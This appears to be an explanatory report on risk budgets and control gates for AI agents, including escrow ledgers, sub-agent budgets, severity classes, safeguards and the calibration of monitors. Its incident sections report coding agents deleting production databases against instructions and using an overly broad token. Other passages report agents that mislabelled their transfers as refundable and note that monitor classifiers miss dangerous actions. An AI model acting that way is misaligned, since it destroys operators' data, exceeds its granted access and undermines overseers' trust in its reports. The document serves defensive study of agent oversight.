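5. Otherwise, set the charge. It must be at least the request's history-conditional risk, and Wang calls the evidence for it a certificate.
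6. If the charge is larger than the available balance, refuse the request or ask for a narrower one.
7. Otherwise, deduct the charge and authorise one execution, in a single transaction.
8. Keep the charge once the action has had a chance to take effect, even if it turns out well. Send every retry through the gate as a new request.

Suppose the software agent has 0.6% of risk left in its budget, as it did after changing the customer table. It asks to run the migration, which carries a risk of 0.5%, and the gate approves, leaving 0.1%. The migration times out halfway. The agent asks to try again, but running the migration on a half-migrated table carries a risk of 0.3%, so the gate refuses. The agent has to find a safer way to finish or ask a human. If the agent had cancelled the migration before it reached the database, the budget would have stayed at 0.6%.

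Retries can use up the budget quickly. A command with a 0.1% risk exhausts a 1% budget if the agent runs it ten times. This is the right result if each attempt adds the same risk, and it soon stops an agent stuck in a loop from doing damage.

Human approval isn't a way around the budget. It produces a new request, which goes back through the gate and incurs its own charge.

Setting the charge remains the hard part, because the scheme assumes valid certificates and Wang doesn't show how to produce them.

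### Giving budget to sub-agents

The escrow doesn't have to stay in one central account. An agent that holds a balance B may spend an amount s on its own actions and give balances B₁, B₂ and so on to its sub-agents, provided that:

s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

For example, the software agent holds 1%, spends 0.2% itself, and gives 0.5% to a sub-agent for the database and 0.3% to one for deployment. The database agent may pass on part of its 0.5% under the same rule. Since transfers don't create budget, the total charges across the tree can't exceed 1%, however deep it grows. Sub-agents that stay in the sandbox get computing time but no risk budget.

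Handing out balances can leave budget with an agent that doesn't need it. If the database agent turns out to need only 0.1%, the deployment agent can't use the other 0.4% unless the ledger can move it back. With a central account, any agent can use whatever is left, but every request has to reach that account.

Copying a balance instead of dividing it breaks the guarantee. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units of money and produces two modified versions of itself. If each version is checked separately, both are within the original limit and each receives the full 100, so together they can spend 200. The same mistake with a 1% risk budget would allow a 2% risk.

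Zhu and Wang show how replacements and rollbacks can cause the same kind of error. If a system activates a new version and shuts down the old one in two separate steps, a crash in between leaves both able to act. Restoring an earlier version from a backup can also bring back the budget it had at that time. Their protocol shuts down the old version and activates its successors in a single transaction. It treats a restored version as a new agent and does not return any budget already spent. The protocol made the correct decision in all 32 prepared test cases, and in each of two software setups. These tests check the accounting in known situations and do not measure how often real agents cause harm.

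### Charging at activation instead of creation

A simpler rule would charge every sub-agent when it starts, as if it had already received authority. Wang proves that charging at activation, when a sub-agent receives authority, is never worse if the charges, the gate's rules and the computing limits are the same. The sub-agents that receive authority are a subset of those that start, so their charges can't add up to more. Any plan that fits the budget under the simpler rule therefore also fits under charging at activation, with the same actions and risk.

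Wang simulated 200,000 episodes to see how much the difference can matter. In each, a parent agent collects several candidate solutions from sub-agents, sees a noisy score for each, and activates the highest-scoring one. The budget is 5% and the charge is 1%. An episode's value is the chosen candidate's true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 0.004 per candidate for computing.

| | Charge at creation | Charge at activation |
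|---|---|---|
| Best number of candidates within the budget | 5 | 14 |
| Quality of the chosen candidate | 0.717 | 0.793 |
| Cost of the search | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Net value | 0.697 | 0.737 |

Wang used half of the episodes to choose the number of candidates and the other half to measure net value. Charging the budget when a candidate is activated, rather than when it is created, raised net value by 5.75%. Both rules activate one candidate per episode, so the actual risk is the same, but charging at creation exhausts the budget after five candidates.

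The size of the gain depends on the numbers Wang chose. If the budget had been 14% instead of 5%, both rules would have allowed 14 candidates and the gain would have disappeared. The comparison also assumes that a charge at creation is final. If the gate returned the charge when a candidate was deleted without leaving the sandbox, the parent could try more than five, one after another. The simulation contains no language models, so it shows how the accounting works but not what a real agent would gain.

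### The threshold at one

Wang's other study looks at what happens when agents with authority keep passing it on and no budget stops them. Suppose each such agent starts m sub-agents on average, and each of these receives authority with probability s. The average number that inherit authority is then:

R = m × s

Each agent with authority also has a probability p of causing a violation itself, independently of the others. Let h be the probability that the whole tree stays clean. For that, the first agent must cause no violation, which has probability 1 − p, and the tree below each sub-agent with authority must stay clean, which again has probability h. If the number of such sub-agents follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), this gives:

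h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1))

Wang solved this equation for a local risk of p = 0.5% and for much smaller values. The middle figure in the last column comes from Wang's approximation for small risks.

| Average number of sub-agents that inherit authority (R) | Episode risk at p = 0.5% | Episode risk at p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

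With R = 0.6, the first agent has 0.6 successors on average, those successors have 0.36 between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents. Multiplying this by each agent's 0.5% risk gives 1.25% for the episode, close to the exact 1.23%. In this case, making each agent 500 times safer makes the episode about 500 times safer.

With R = 1.4, each generation is on average 40% larger than the last. Some trees still die out early because their first few agents happen to have no successors, but 51.1% grow forever. In those trees, even a tiny local risk eventually causes a violation, so making the agents safer only delays it. When R is exactly 1, the episode's risk falls with the square root of the local risk, so agents have to become 100 times safer to make the episode ten times safer.

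The threshold limits how freely agents may pass on authority, but not how widely they may search. An agent can start three sub-agents on average and stay below the threshold if fewer than a third of them receive authority. This is why Wang advises spawning sub-agents freely but granting authority sparingly.

The 51.86% is an extreme case because real trees are finite. With the same p and R but only three layers of sub-agents, as in Anthropic's default, the same recursion gives a risk of about 3.4%, which is still seven times the risk of a single agent. Real agents also share models and tools, so they may fail together. If a shared defect causes harm in 0.5% of episodes, the episode's risk can't fall below 0.5%, however rarely agents fail for other reasons.

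With valid certificates and a hard budget, the episode's risk stays within δ whether R is above or below the threshold, because the gate stops approving requests once the escrow is empty. R then indicates how soon the escrow is likely to run out. If every agent with authority incurs a charge r, the average total charge is r/(1 − R), which is within δ only if R is at most 1 − r/δ. With a budget of 1%, this limit is 0.9 for a charge of 0.1% and 0.5 for a charge of 0.5%. The operator still needs the escrow because the total for a single episode can be far above the average.

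### Saving budget for later requests

The escrow allocates budget first come, first served, so minor requests can use up what the migration needs. A late action can therefore be left without enough budget here too, because of earlier actions' use rather than its position.

Wang's remedy is to set a minimum value that an agent should gain per unit of risk. The operator lists the types of agent, such as planners and deployers, and the ways each type can work. For each way of working, the operator gives its value, the computing it uses, its charge against the risk budget and the average number of sub-agents that will inherit authority. A linear program (an optimization with only linear formulas) then finds the best mix within the budgets, along with the minimum value per unit of risk. If each additional sub-agent with authority adds less value per unit of risk than the last, an agent should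 add them only as long as they meet that minimum. The method uses averages over many runs instead of the length of the run, and an operator can estimate these averages from past episodes if the new ones are similar.

A gate can also use a forecast directly, by dividing the remaining budget by the predicted number of risky requests still to come. With 0.6% left and three requests predicted, the next one may use up to 0.2%. Each share comes out of what remains, so a wrong forecast can reduce the amount of useful work done but can't push the total above δ.

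Such forecasts should get better as the run proceeds. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) predicted how many tokens an agent would use on real software problems. For GPT-5.4, the average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the run to 80,000 for updates during it, partly because less of the run was left to predict. A gate would have to forecast risky requests instead of tokens. It could also set aside a fixed amount for an action that the job clearly requires, such as 0.5% for the migration, and let the agent use only the rest before that action.

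## How should actions of very unequal stakes be charged?

Few of an agent's actions can do lasting damage. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Calls that pay, refund, delete, update, send or create something made up 22% of all tool calls. They were usually sparse within a run and clustered near its end.

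An agent can undo many of those effects, for instance by changing a record back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. At that rate, a 300-step episode would contain two or three irreversible actions. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model labelled each call without seeing the rest of its run. The sample was also nearly half software engineering, where version control makes most edits easy to reverse.

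A single call can do more harm than all the other steps in an episode. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, says that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the attached backups in one call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the database's host, Railway, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it on an old interface that deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

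### A worked episode

Suppose the company widens its definition of a violation. It still fears losing customer records, but it now also counts a message that sends private data to the wrong person, and an edit that breaks something beyond repair. The risk budget is still 1%, and the software agent's 300 steps look like this:

| Action | Number | Risk of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and logs | 260 | 0 | 0 |
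| Reversible edits | 36 | 0.001% | 0.036% |
| Messages to customers | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Migration of the live database | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Whole episode | 300 | | 0.836% |

If the gate charges each action its own risk, the whole job fits within the budget, with 0.164% to spare. An even split would allow each action only 0.0033%, which would block the three messages and the migration, the four actions the job exists for, and leave 96% of the budget unused.

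Charging by risk solves that problem but doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. If the agent sent five more messages instead of running the migration, the episode's total would again be 0.836%, even though the worst outcome of the messages is an embarrassing email and the migration might destroy the company's database.

To compare the two, the company needs a measure of severity. Suppose a bad edit costs it $1,000, a bad message $10,000 and a lost database $1 million. These figures, like the risks, are invented, but they are enough to compare four ways of accounting for severity.

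### Expected loss

The simplest remedy is to multiply each action's risk by the loss it could cause, and to budget the total:

charge = pᵢ × cᵢ, and the charges may add up to at most B

Here pᵢ is the probability that action i goes wrong and cᵢ is the loss if it does. The migration's charge is 0.5% of $1 million, or $5,000. The charges for the three messages total $30, and those for the 36 edits total 36 cents. The migration accounts for 60% of the episode's probability of a violation, but more than 99% of its expected loss. Replacing the migration with five more messages lowers the expected loss from $5,030 to $80.

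Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that expected losses add up whether or not the steps are independent. They also prove a counterpart of Wang's theorem in which each charge must be at least the action's expected loss given the history.

Unlike a charge in probability alone, a charge in dollars also lets the company compare the risk with the value of the work. If the migration saves 20 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it is worth $2,000, so a $5,000 expected loss is too much.

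The trouble is that an average can look harmless when the worst case is ruinous. A 0.5% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing $10,000, though the company could shrug off the second and might not survive the first. Ono and colleagues object to planners that limit expected costs because such a limit can't strictly bound the probability of a violation. For losses, which are never negative, it does give some protection through Markov's inequality:

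P(loss of at least x) ≤ B/x

If an agent's expected loss is capped at $1,000, its chance of losing $1 million or more is at most 0.1%. But the same budget also allows 100 messages charged at $10 each, with a nearly 10% chance that at least one goes wrong. An expected-loss budget therefore lets the agent trade a small chance of disaster for a large chance of minor harm, or the reverse, at a rate set by the price assigned to each harm. Those prices are hard to set, since few companies know what losing their customers' records would cost.

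### Tail measures

Some risk measures from finance cover only the bad outcomes. The value-at-risk at 99% is the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed in at least 99% of episodes. The conditional value-at-risk at 99%, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, argue for a measure of this kind because most of an agent's runs cost almost nothing, so an average over all of them hides the few severe ones. They use a general form:

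M = ∫ σ(u) F⁻¹(u) du, from u = α to u = 1

F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a share u of episodes doesn't exceed, and α is where the tail begins. The weight σ(u) is larger for worse outcomes and totals 1. If the weight is constant instead, M is the conditional value-at-risk.

Such a measure separates the two gambles above. The average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is $500,000 for the rare disaster and $10,000 for the frequent small loss.

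However, a tail measure adds information beyond the expected loss only if its tail is narrower than the probability of a loss. In the worked episode, violations occur in only 0.836% of episodes, so all of them fall within the worst 1%. The average loss over that 1% is therefore the expected loss divided by 0.01, or about $503,000, and limiting it to $100,000 is the same as limiting the expected loss to $1,000. To get new information, the company would have to use a narrower tail, such as the worst 0.1% of episodes, where the average loss is the full $1 million.

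A more serious flaw of value-at-risk is that it is not subadditive, meaning that the risk of a whole can exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. The migration succeeds 99.5% of the time, so its value-at-risk at 99% is zero. Three such migrations have a combined failure risk of about 1.5%, so their joint value-at-risk is $1 million, but the three separate charges add up to zero. Conditional value-at-risk is subadditive, and it also has the other three properties that *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists for a coherent risk measure: monotonicity, positive homogeneity and translational invariance.

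Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's scheme charges each action a quantile of the loss that would remain after any recovery. Their simulated agents buy supplies, and every purchase leaves some loss, so the 95th percentile (52% of the purchase price) is a sensible charge. The same rule would charge nothing for the migration, because it causes no loss at least 95% of the time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this quantile measure, value-at-risk, is not subadditive, and their budget would also work with expected shortfall.

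Even conditional value-at-risk suits an adaptive agent badly, because it lacks the tower property. Suppose half of all episodes always lose $10,000, and the other half have a 0.2% chance of losing $50,000. Within each half, the worst 1% of outcomes average $10,000. But measured at the start, before the agent knows which half it is in, the worst 1% include every $50,000 loss and average $14,000. A gate can therefore keep every branch within a limit and still exceed that limit overall, which can't happen with probabilities or expected losses.

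Tail risks are also hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues sample several possible results of each proposed action, score them using rules and a language model, and check the tail of the scores against the remaining budget. Ten samples would have a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs 0.5% of the time. The budget also limits a score that doesn't translate into dollars or a probability of harm.

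### A budget for each severity class

Another remedy keeps probabilities and gives each class of harm its own limit:

P(at least one violation of class k or worse) ≤ δₖ

Ono and colleagues set separate risk limits for minor and serious failures in their air taxi example. One version of the flight plan allows a 1% chance of failing to reach the scenic region or the destination as planned, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone.

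The company could keep its 1% budget for violations of any kind and add a 0.1% budget for catastrophes, such as the loss of the database. Each action then draws on every budget that covers a violation it could cause. The edits and messages use 0.336% of the general budget. The migration would fit there too, but its 0.5% risk is five times the catastrophe budget, so the gate refuses it. If the agent first cuts the risk of permanent loss to 0.05% by making a backup and testing that it restores, the gate approves the migration and half of the catastrophe budget remains.

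The mathematics of the earlier sections still applies, since each account is an ordinary risk budget with its own ledger. The company only has to sort harms into classes, which is much easier than assigning each harm a value. Minor risks also can't use up the budget for major ones.

Zhang and colleagues showed in a simulation that limiting severe harm and limiting average harm are different goals. They compared gates that could send actions to a further check, a sandbox or a human, all using the same amount of computation. When the gate prioritized actions by expected loss, 5.82% of episodes contained a severe failure. When it prioritized them by severity alone, only 4.38% did, but the average harm per episode was 13% higher. An operator who mainly fears catastrophes would prefer to prioritize by severity.

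Dividing losses into classes creates abrupt jumps at the boundaries. If catastrophes begin at $1 million, a loss of $990,000 counts the same as a bad email. More classes would make the jumps smaller, but each class needs its own limit and estimates, and the limits for the worst classes are very small. Showing that migrations meet even a 0.05% limit would take about 6,000 of them without a loss.

### Hard bans

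The operator may want to ban some actions instead of giving them a risk budget. Nothing in the software agent's job requires it to delete the backups, so the company can forbid that without estimating how often it would go wrong. Unlike a budget, a ban can't be used up, and nobody can loosen it by arguing over a few hundredths of a percent.

The checker in *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the agent's actions. It returns two separate results: a hard gate, which acts as a ban, and a running total of loss. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full reversibility weight, an action that the agent can only compensate for keeps part of it, and an action with irreversible or external effects scores zero.

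A ban works only if something other than the agent enforces it. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), it had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But its access permissions still allowed it to delete the data, so nothing outside the agent enforced the instruction. The token at PocketOS also gave far more access than the task needed. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

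Bans also block useful work. A ban on changes to the live database would make the episode safe, but it would stop the agent from doing its task. The ban would apply even if a backup had made the risk small.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the worked episode and to two alternatives, assuming that violations never coincide and that a migration the company can fully reverse is not a violation.

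| Rule | Original plan | Migration with a tested backup | Five more messages, no migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, at most 1% | 0.836%: approve | 0.386%: approve | 0.836%: approve |
| Expected loss, at most $1,000 | $5,030: refuse | $530: approve | $80: approve |
| Average of the worst 1%, at most $100,000 | $503,000: refuse | $53,000: approve | $8,000: approve |
| Catastrophe, at most 0.1% | 0.5%: refuse | 0.05%: approve | 0: approve |
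| Ban on live migrations | refuse | refuse | approve |

The three middle rules give the same answer here because one possible loss is much larger than the others. Of the three, the catastrophe budget needs the least information, which makes it the best default for an agent like this one. It works best together with the general 1% budget, which limits how much smaller harms add up, and with bans on actions that no task needs. Expected loss is more useful for deciding how much effort a safeguard is worth.

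### Buying risk down

An agent that can't afford an action may be able to make it cheaper. It can rehearse the migration on a copy, make a backup, or ask a human to check the command. Zhang and colleagues describe each of these by a residual multiplier γ, the fraction of the risk that remains afterwards. Measured in dollars, a safeguard pays for itself if:

(1 − γ) × p × c > cost of the safeguard

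The tested backup multiplies the migration's $5,000 expected loss by 0.1, which removes $4,500 of it. If the backup takes an engineer three hours, it costs $300. A human check of a message might take three minutes, cost $5, and remove $9 of a $10 expected loss. The same check on a reversible edit would remove less than a cent. When the risk budget is nearly exhausted, a safeguard can be worth more than the expected loss it removes, because reducing risk leaves room in the budget for other work.

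The safeguard has to suit the action. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 7.02% of episodes had a severe failure under their full method, compared with 15.53% when a second check was the only safeguard allowed and the amount of computing was the same. They assumed the safeguards' multipliers (0.42 for a check, 0.15 for a sandbox and 0.04 for human approval) instead of measuring them. When every safeguard was half as effective as assumed, the severe failure rate rose to 21%.

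In the same simulation, Zhang and colleagues also tested a risk budget for the whole episode, using a ledger that limited the expected loss from actions run without a safeguard. With the same amount of computing, the share of episodes with a severe failure rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once the ledger was full, the gate sent even low-risk actions at the end of the episode for extra checks, which left less capacity to check dangerous ones. However, the version with the ledger asked humans for approval half as often, and for a given number of approvals the two versions did about equally well.

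This is a reason not to use the remaining balance to decide which actions to scrutinize. Giving risk a constant weight, as the equal-benefit rule does, works better for that, and the budget can limit which actions are allowed. The test provides little evidence about hard budgets, because a full ledger there only triggered more checks, whereas Wang's gate would refuse the action.

#### Backups and rehearsals

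A backup reduces the charge only if it survives the failure it is meant to repair. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also deleted the attached backups or, as Railway describes it, at least made them look unavailable. The multiplier is therefore the chance that the backup fails *given that the migration has gone wrong*. If one mistake can destroy both the database and the backup, the multiplier is close to 1, however reliable the backup normally is.

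Restoring a backup can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with files and small databases. Restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased what a colleague had written in the meantime. Removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it did before, but also deleted a row someone else had since added. In their scheme, a backup lowers an action's class only if the system confirms the backup before the action runs.

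A backup can't unsend a message, so the only useful safeguards for disclosures come beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi don't let a deployment lower a disclosure's class.

A rehearsal on a copy of the system lowers the chance of an error, provided that the error would also appear on the copy. A canary rollout, which applies a change to a small part of the system first, mainly limits the size of the loss. If the agent migrates 1% of the customers and then stops to check, a failure at that stage can damage at most those records. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends such rollouts, with automatic triggers for reversing the change. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems. The multipliers are therefore least certain for the actions that use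 most of the budget.

#### Human approval

The ledger should distinguish between a person checking a request and a person accepting its risk. A reviewer who checks the command and would catch most errors lowers the risk, so the charge should fall too. If the person merely accepts the risk because the job is urgent, the risk doesn't change. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler handle this second case with a separate allocation. The approver grants an exception, which is recorded in the ledger without increasing the ordinary budget. This preserves a record of how much risk people chose to take beyond the original limit.

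Reviewers' attention is also limited. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them were still watching. But people who must approve all 40 actions that change something in the worked episode will probably review each one less carefully than if they had to approve only four.

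#### Changing the tools

Some of the easiest ways to reduce an action's charge are changes made outside the agent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed every deletion made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. If an agent makes the same call now, people have two days to notice the mistake. This change lowers the charge for every customer's agent in every later episode.

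*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this a general principle. It sorts actions into those with nothing to undo, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can make actions easier to undo, such as adding a way to undo a call or moving the irreversible steps to the end. A better model, planner or prompt can't do this. A better model can still lower the charge by making a mistake less likely, while changes to the tools or workflow lower it by making the mistake easier to undo.

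### Losses that share no unit

The dollar figures in the worked episode conceal a difficulty. Lost records, a day of downtime and a breach of privacy law harm different people in different ways, and any exchange rate between them would be arbitrary. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest charging a vector in such cases, with one entry for each kind of loss and a separate limit on each:

charges of kind j may add up to at most Bⱼ, for every j

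The gate approves an action only if every account has enough budget left to cover it. For example, the migration might use 0.05% of the budget for lost records and half an hour of the budget for expected downtime, while a message draws only on the budget for privacy breaches.

Separate budgets let a company avoid stating how it weighs one kind of harm against another, but its limits still imply a weighting. If a little more privacy budget would let the agent finish $500 of extra work, and a little more downtime budget would let it finish $5, the limits imply a view about which harm matters more. An operator can use such comparisons to find limits that are out of proportion. Each extra budget also adds a limit that can make the gate refuse an action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler didn't test vector charges in their simulation.

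### Who sets the classes?

An agent should not decide for itself which of its actions are free and which could be catastrophic. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's procurement simulation, agents that falsely declared their final transfers as refundable caused losses above the limit in 77% of runs. In their design, a trusted registry instead assigns each action a class based on the tool's identity and the form of the request. Anything unrecognised is put in the class with the highest charge that might apply. Classifying actions is worthwhile when the labels are accurate, since agents then completed purchases worth 1.8 times as much as under a cap on the face value of all purchases.

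Tool makers could supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but according to the protocol, such marks are unreliable unless the source is trustworthy. Waghmare and Sufi built their own registry with AI assistance, sorting 536 tools into five classes, from read-only (62.1%) to a top class for irreversible effects and disclosures (21.5%). Their label differed from the class implied by the maker's marks for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two.

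People also disagree about ratings. Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might have seen a change or who could reverse it. Because Sufi was a coauthor and worked from AI suggestions, the comparison can't establish which labels are right, but it shows that two careful passes over the same tools can produce very different charges.

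A tool's name often isn't enough to determine its class. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data, so a registry that charges nothing for such queries can leave some changes uncharged. The right class can also depend on earlier steps. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's gate assigns the top class to any call that could send data out of the system, unless the operator has approved the destination. The three messages in the worked episode would therefore need a larger charge if the agent had opened customer records before writing the messages.

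## Where do the risk estimates come from, and what if they are wrong?

A ledger adds up whatever charges it receives, and in the worked episode they total 0.836%. If every estimate is ten times too low, the real risk is up to 8.4%, but the ledger still shows 0.836%. Such an error is slow to correct from experience, because even at a risk of 8.4% per episode, there is about a 42% chance that ten episodes in a row end without a violation.

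Wang's theorem requires each charge to be at least the step's risk given the history so far. Wang points out that a learned monitor's score doesn't meet that condition by itself. Someone has to show that the score corresponds to a frequency of harm.

Many estimators rank cases better than they estimate probabilities. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, they group predictions by stated probability and average the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group. This average is called the expected calibration error.

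An estimator can do very well on the first measure and still produce useless decisions. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 1, but with its inherited threshold its decisions were no better than chance. Resetting the threshold with 24 examples raised its balanced accuracy to 97.2%. A good ranking can be enough for a gate that only sorts actions, but a ledger adds the estimates together, so their values must also be right.

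### The agent's own confidence

The easiest way to get a risk estimate is to ask the agent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same models how likely each finished patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Later models may be better calibrated.

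One remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequencies. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaled estimates are right on average, but they barely separate good patches from bad ones, because rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged and the AUROC was only 0.58. The remaining error of 0.01 is also one percentage point, which is as large as the software agent's entire risk budget.

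Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. The ranking seemed to improve slightly for Claude and Gemini too, whereas GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches.

A gate needs its risk estimate before a step, when the agent has seen only part of the run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the final step, the average AUROC for predicting a wrong answer was 0.85. Halfway through the run it was no higher than 0.60, and at 90% it was still below 0.70. One reason is that early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later abandoned. On one benchmark, 87% of runs changed direction at least once. The danger of the next command depends less on such changes, so it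 may be easier for a gate to estimate.

Training can improve an agent's risk estimates, though perhaps not for individual attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded fairly small models for stating confidence that matched the outcome. The agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but the study didn't establish that it could tell a bad attempt from a good attempt at the same task. An operator could use such estimates to deduct more from the risk budget for hard tasks, but they might not show when an attempt at an easy task is going wrong.

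All these studies measure whether the agent completes its task. An agent can be overconfident about fixing a bug and still know exactly which command deletes a table. But there is another reason not to let it set its own risk charges. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compared, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to.

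### A separate monitor

A second model can review each action instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. There were only 52 dangerous actions because each required an agent to attempt one and someone to notice and label it. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

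*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. The tests had to use synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project. In each session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that used 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted.

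| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier | 1,000 synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Claude Code classifier | 52 actions from real sessions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Claude Code classifier | 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Claude Code classifier | 128 ambiguous scenarios (Machine Heart) | 81% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
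| Paid testers | The same 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 86.4% |

The results for Claude Code range from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably matters more. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from real sessions, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A test made up of ambiguous permissions concentrates on cases where that mistake is likely.

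The risk to deduct from the budget for an approved action depends on both the classifier's miss rate and how often the agent proposes harmful actions. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's proposed actions would cause a violation, and the classifier misses 17% of those. Then about 17 of every 100,000 proposals are harmful and get through, so an approved action carries a risk of about 0.017%. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, the risk is about 0.17%. Over the 40 actions that change something in the worked episode, the total risk is 0.7% in the first case and 6.9% in the second. The operator therefore has to know how often the agent proposes harmful actions, and can't learn this from a test set in which the number of dangerous cases was chosen.

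The same test casts doubt on some of the safeguard multipliers from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval leaves 4% of an action's risk and that a second check leaves 42%. In Anthropic's test, human approval left 86% and the automated check left 11%. The testers were clicking through routine requests on code that wasn't theirs, so a database engineer who has to approve a single migration should do much better. But the testers also became less attentive as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

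A monitor's estimate can also change with the stakes, even though the probability of failure doesn't. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI code reviewers received identical patches and evidence. Only the stated cost of a wrong approval varied, from equal to that of a wrong rejection to ten times as much. For three of the reviewers, the average reported probability of failure changed by 6.8 to 9.6 percentage points. At ten-to-one costs, a reviewer should reject any patch with more than a one in eleven (9.1%) chance of failing, so a shift of this size can determine whether a patch is approved.

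Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the model only for a risk estimate and applying the costs in ordinary code. For a risk budget, the monitor's prompt should therefore leave out the remaining balance and the urgency of the job.

### Learned predictors of consequences

Some guards learn from recorded runs how danger develops. *DreamGuard* trains such a guard and sets its thresholds on one benchmark, then applies the same thresholds to three others. On the original benchmark, the guard missed 3.7% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, it missed 23.1% and raised false alarms in 29.4%. On the remaining two, it missed 25.8% and 22.8%. The paper suggests recalibrating the guard with data from wherever it will be used.

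*DreamGuard* calibrates its thresholds to limit false alarms. It takes a set of safe runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it. This controls how often the guard interrupts harmless work, but it doesn't measure how often a step with a given score leads to harm.

One of its two scores combines how likely a hazard is with how near it is, and isn't meant to be a probability. During training, the target for this score is 1 at the first hazardous step and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, and 0.26 three steps before. A ledger that deducted the score from the risk budget at every step would count the same hazard several times.

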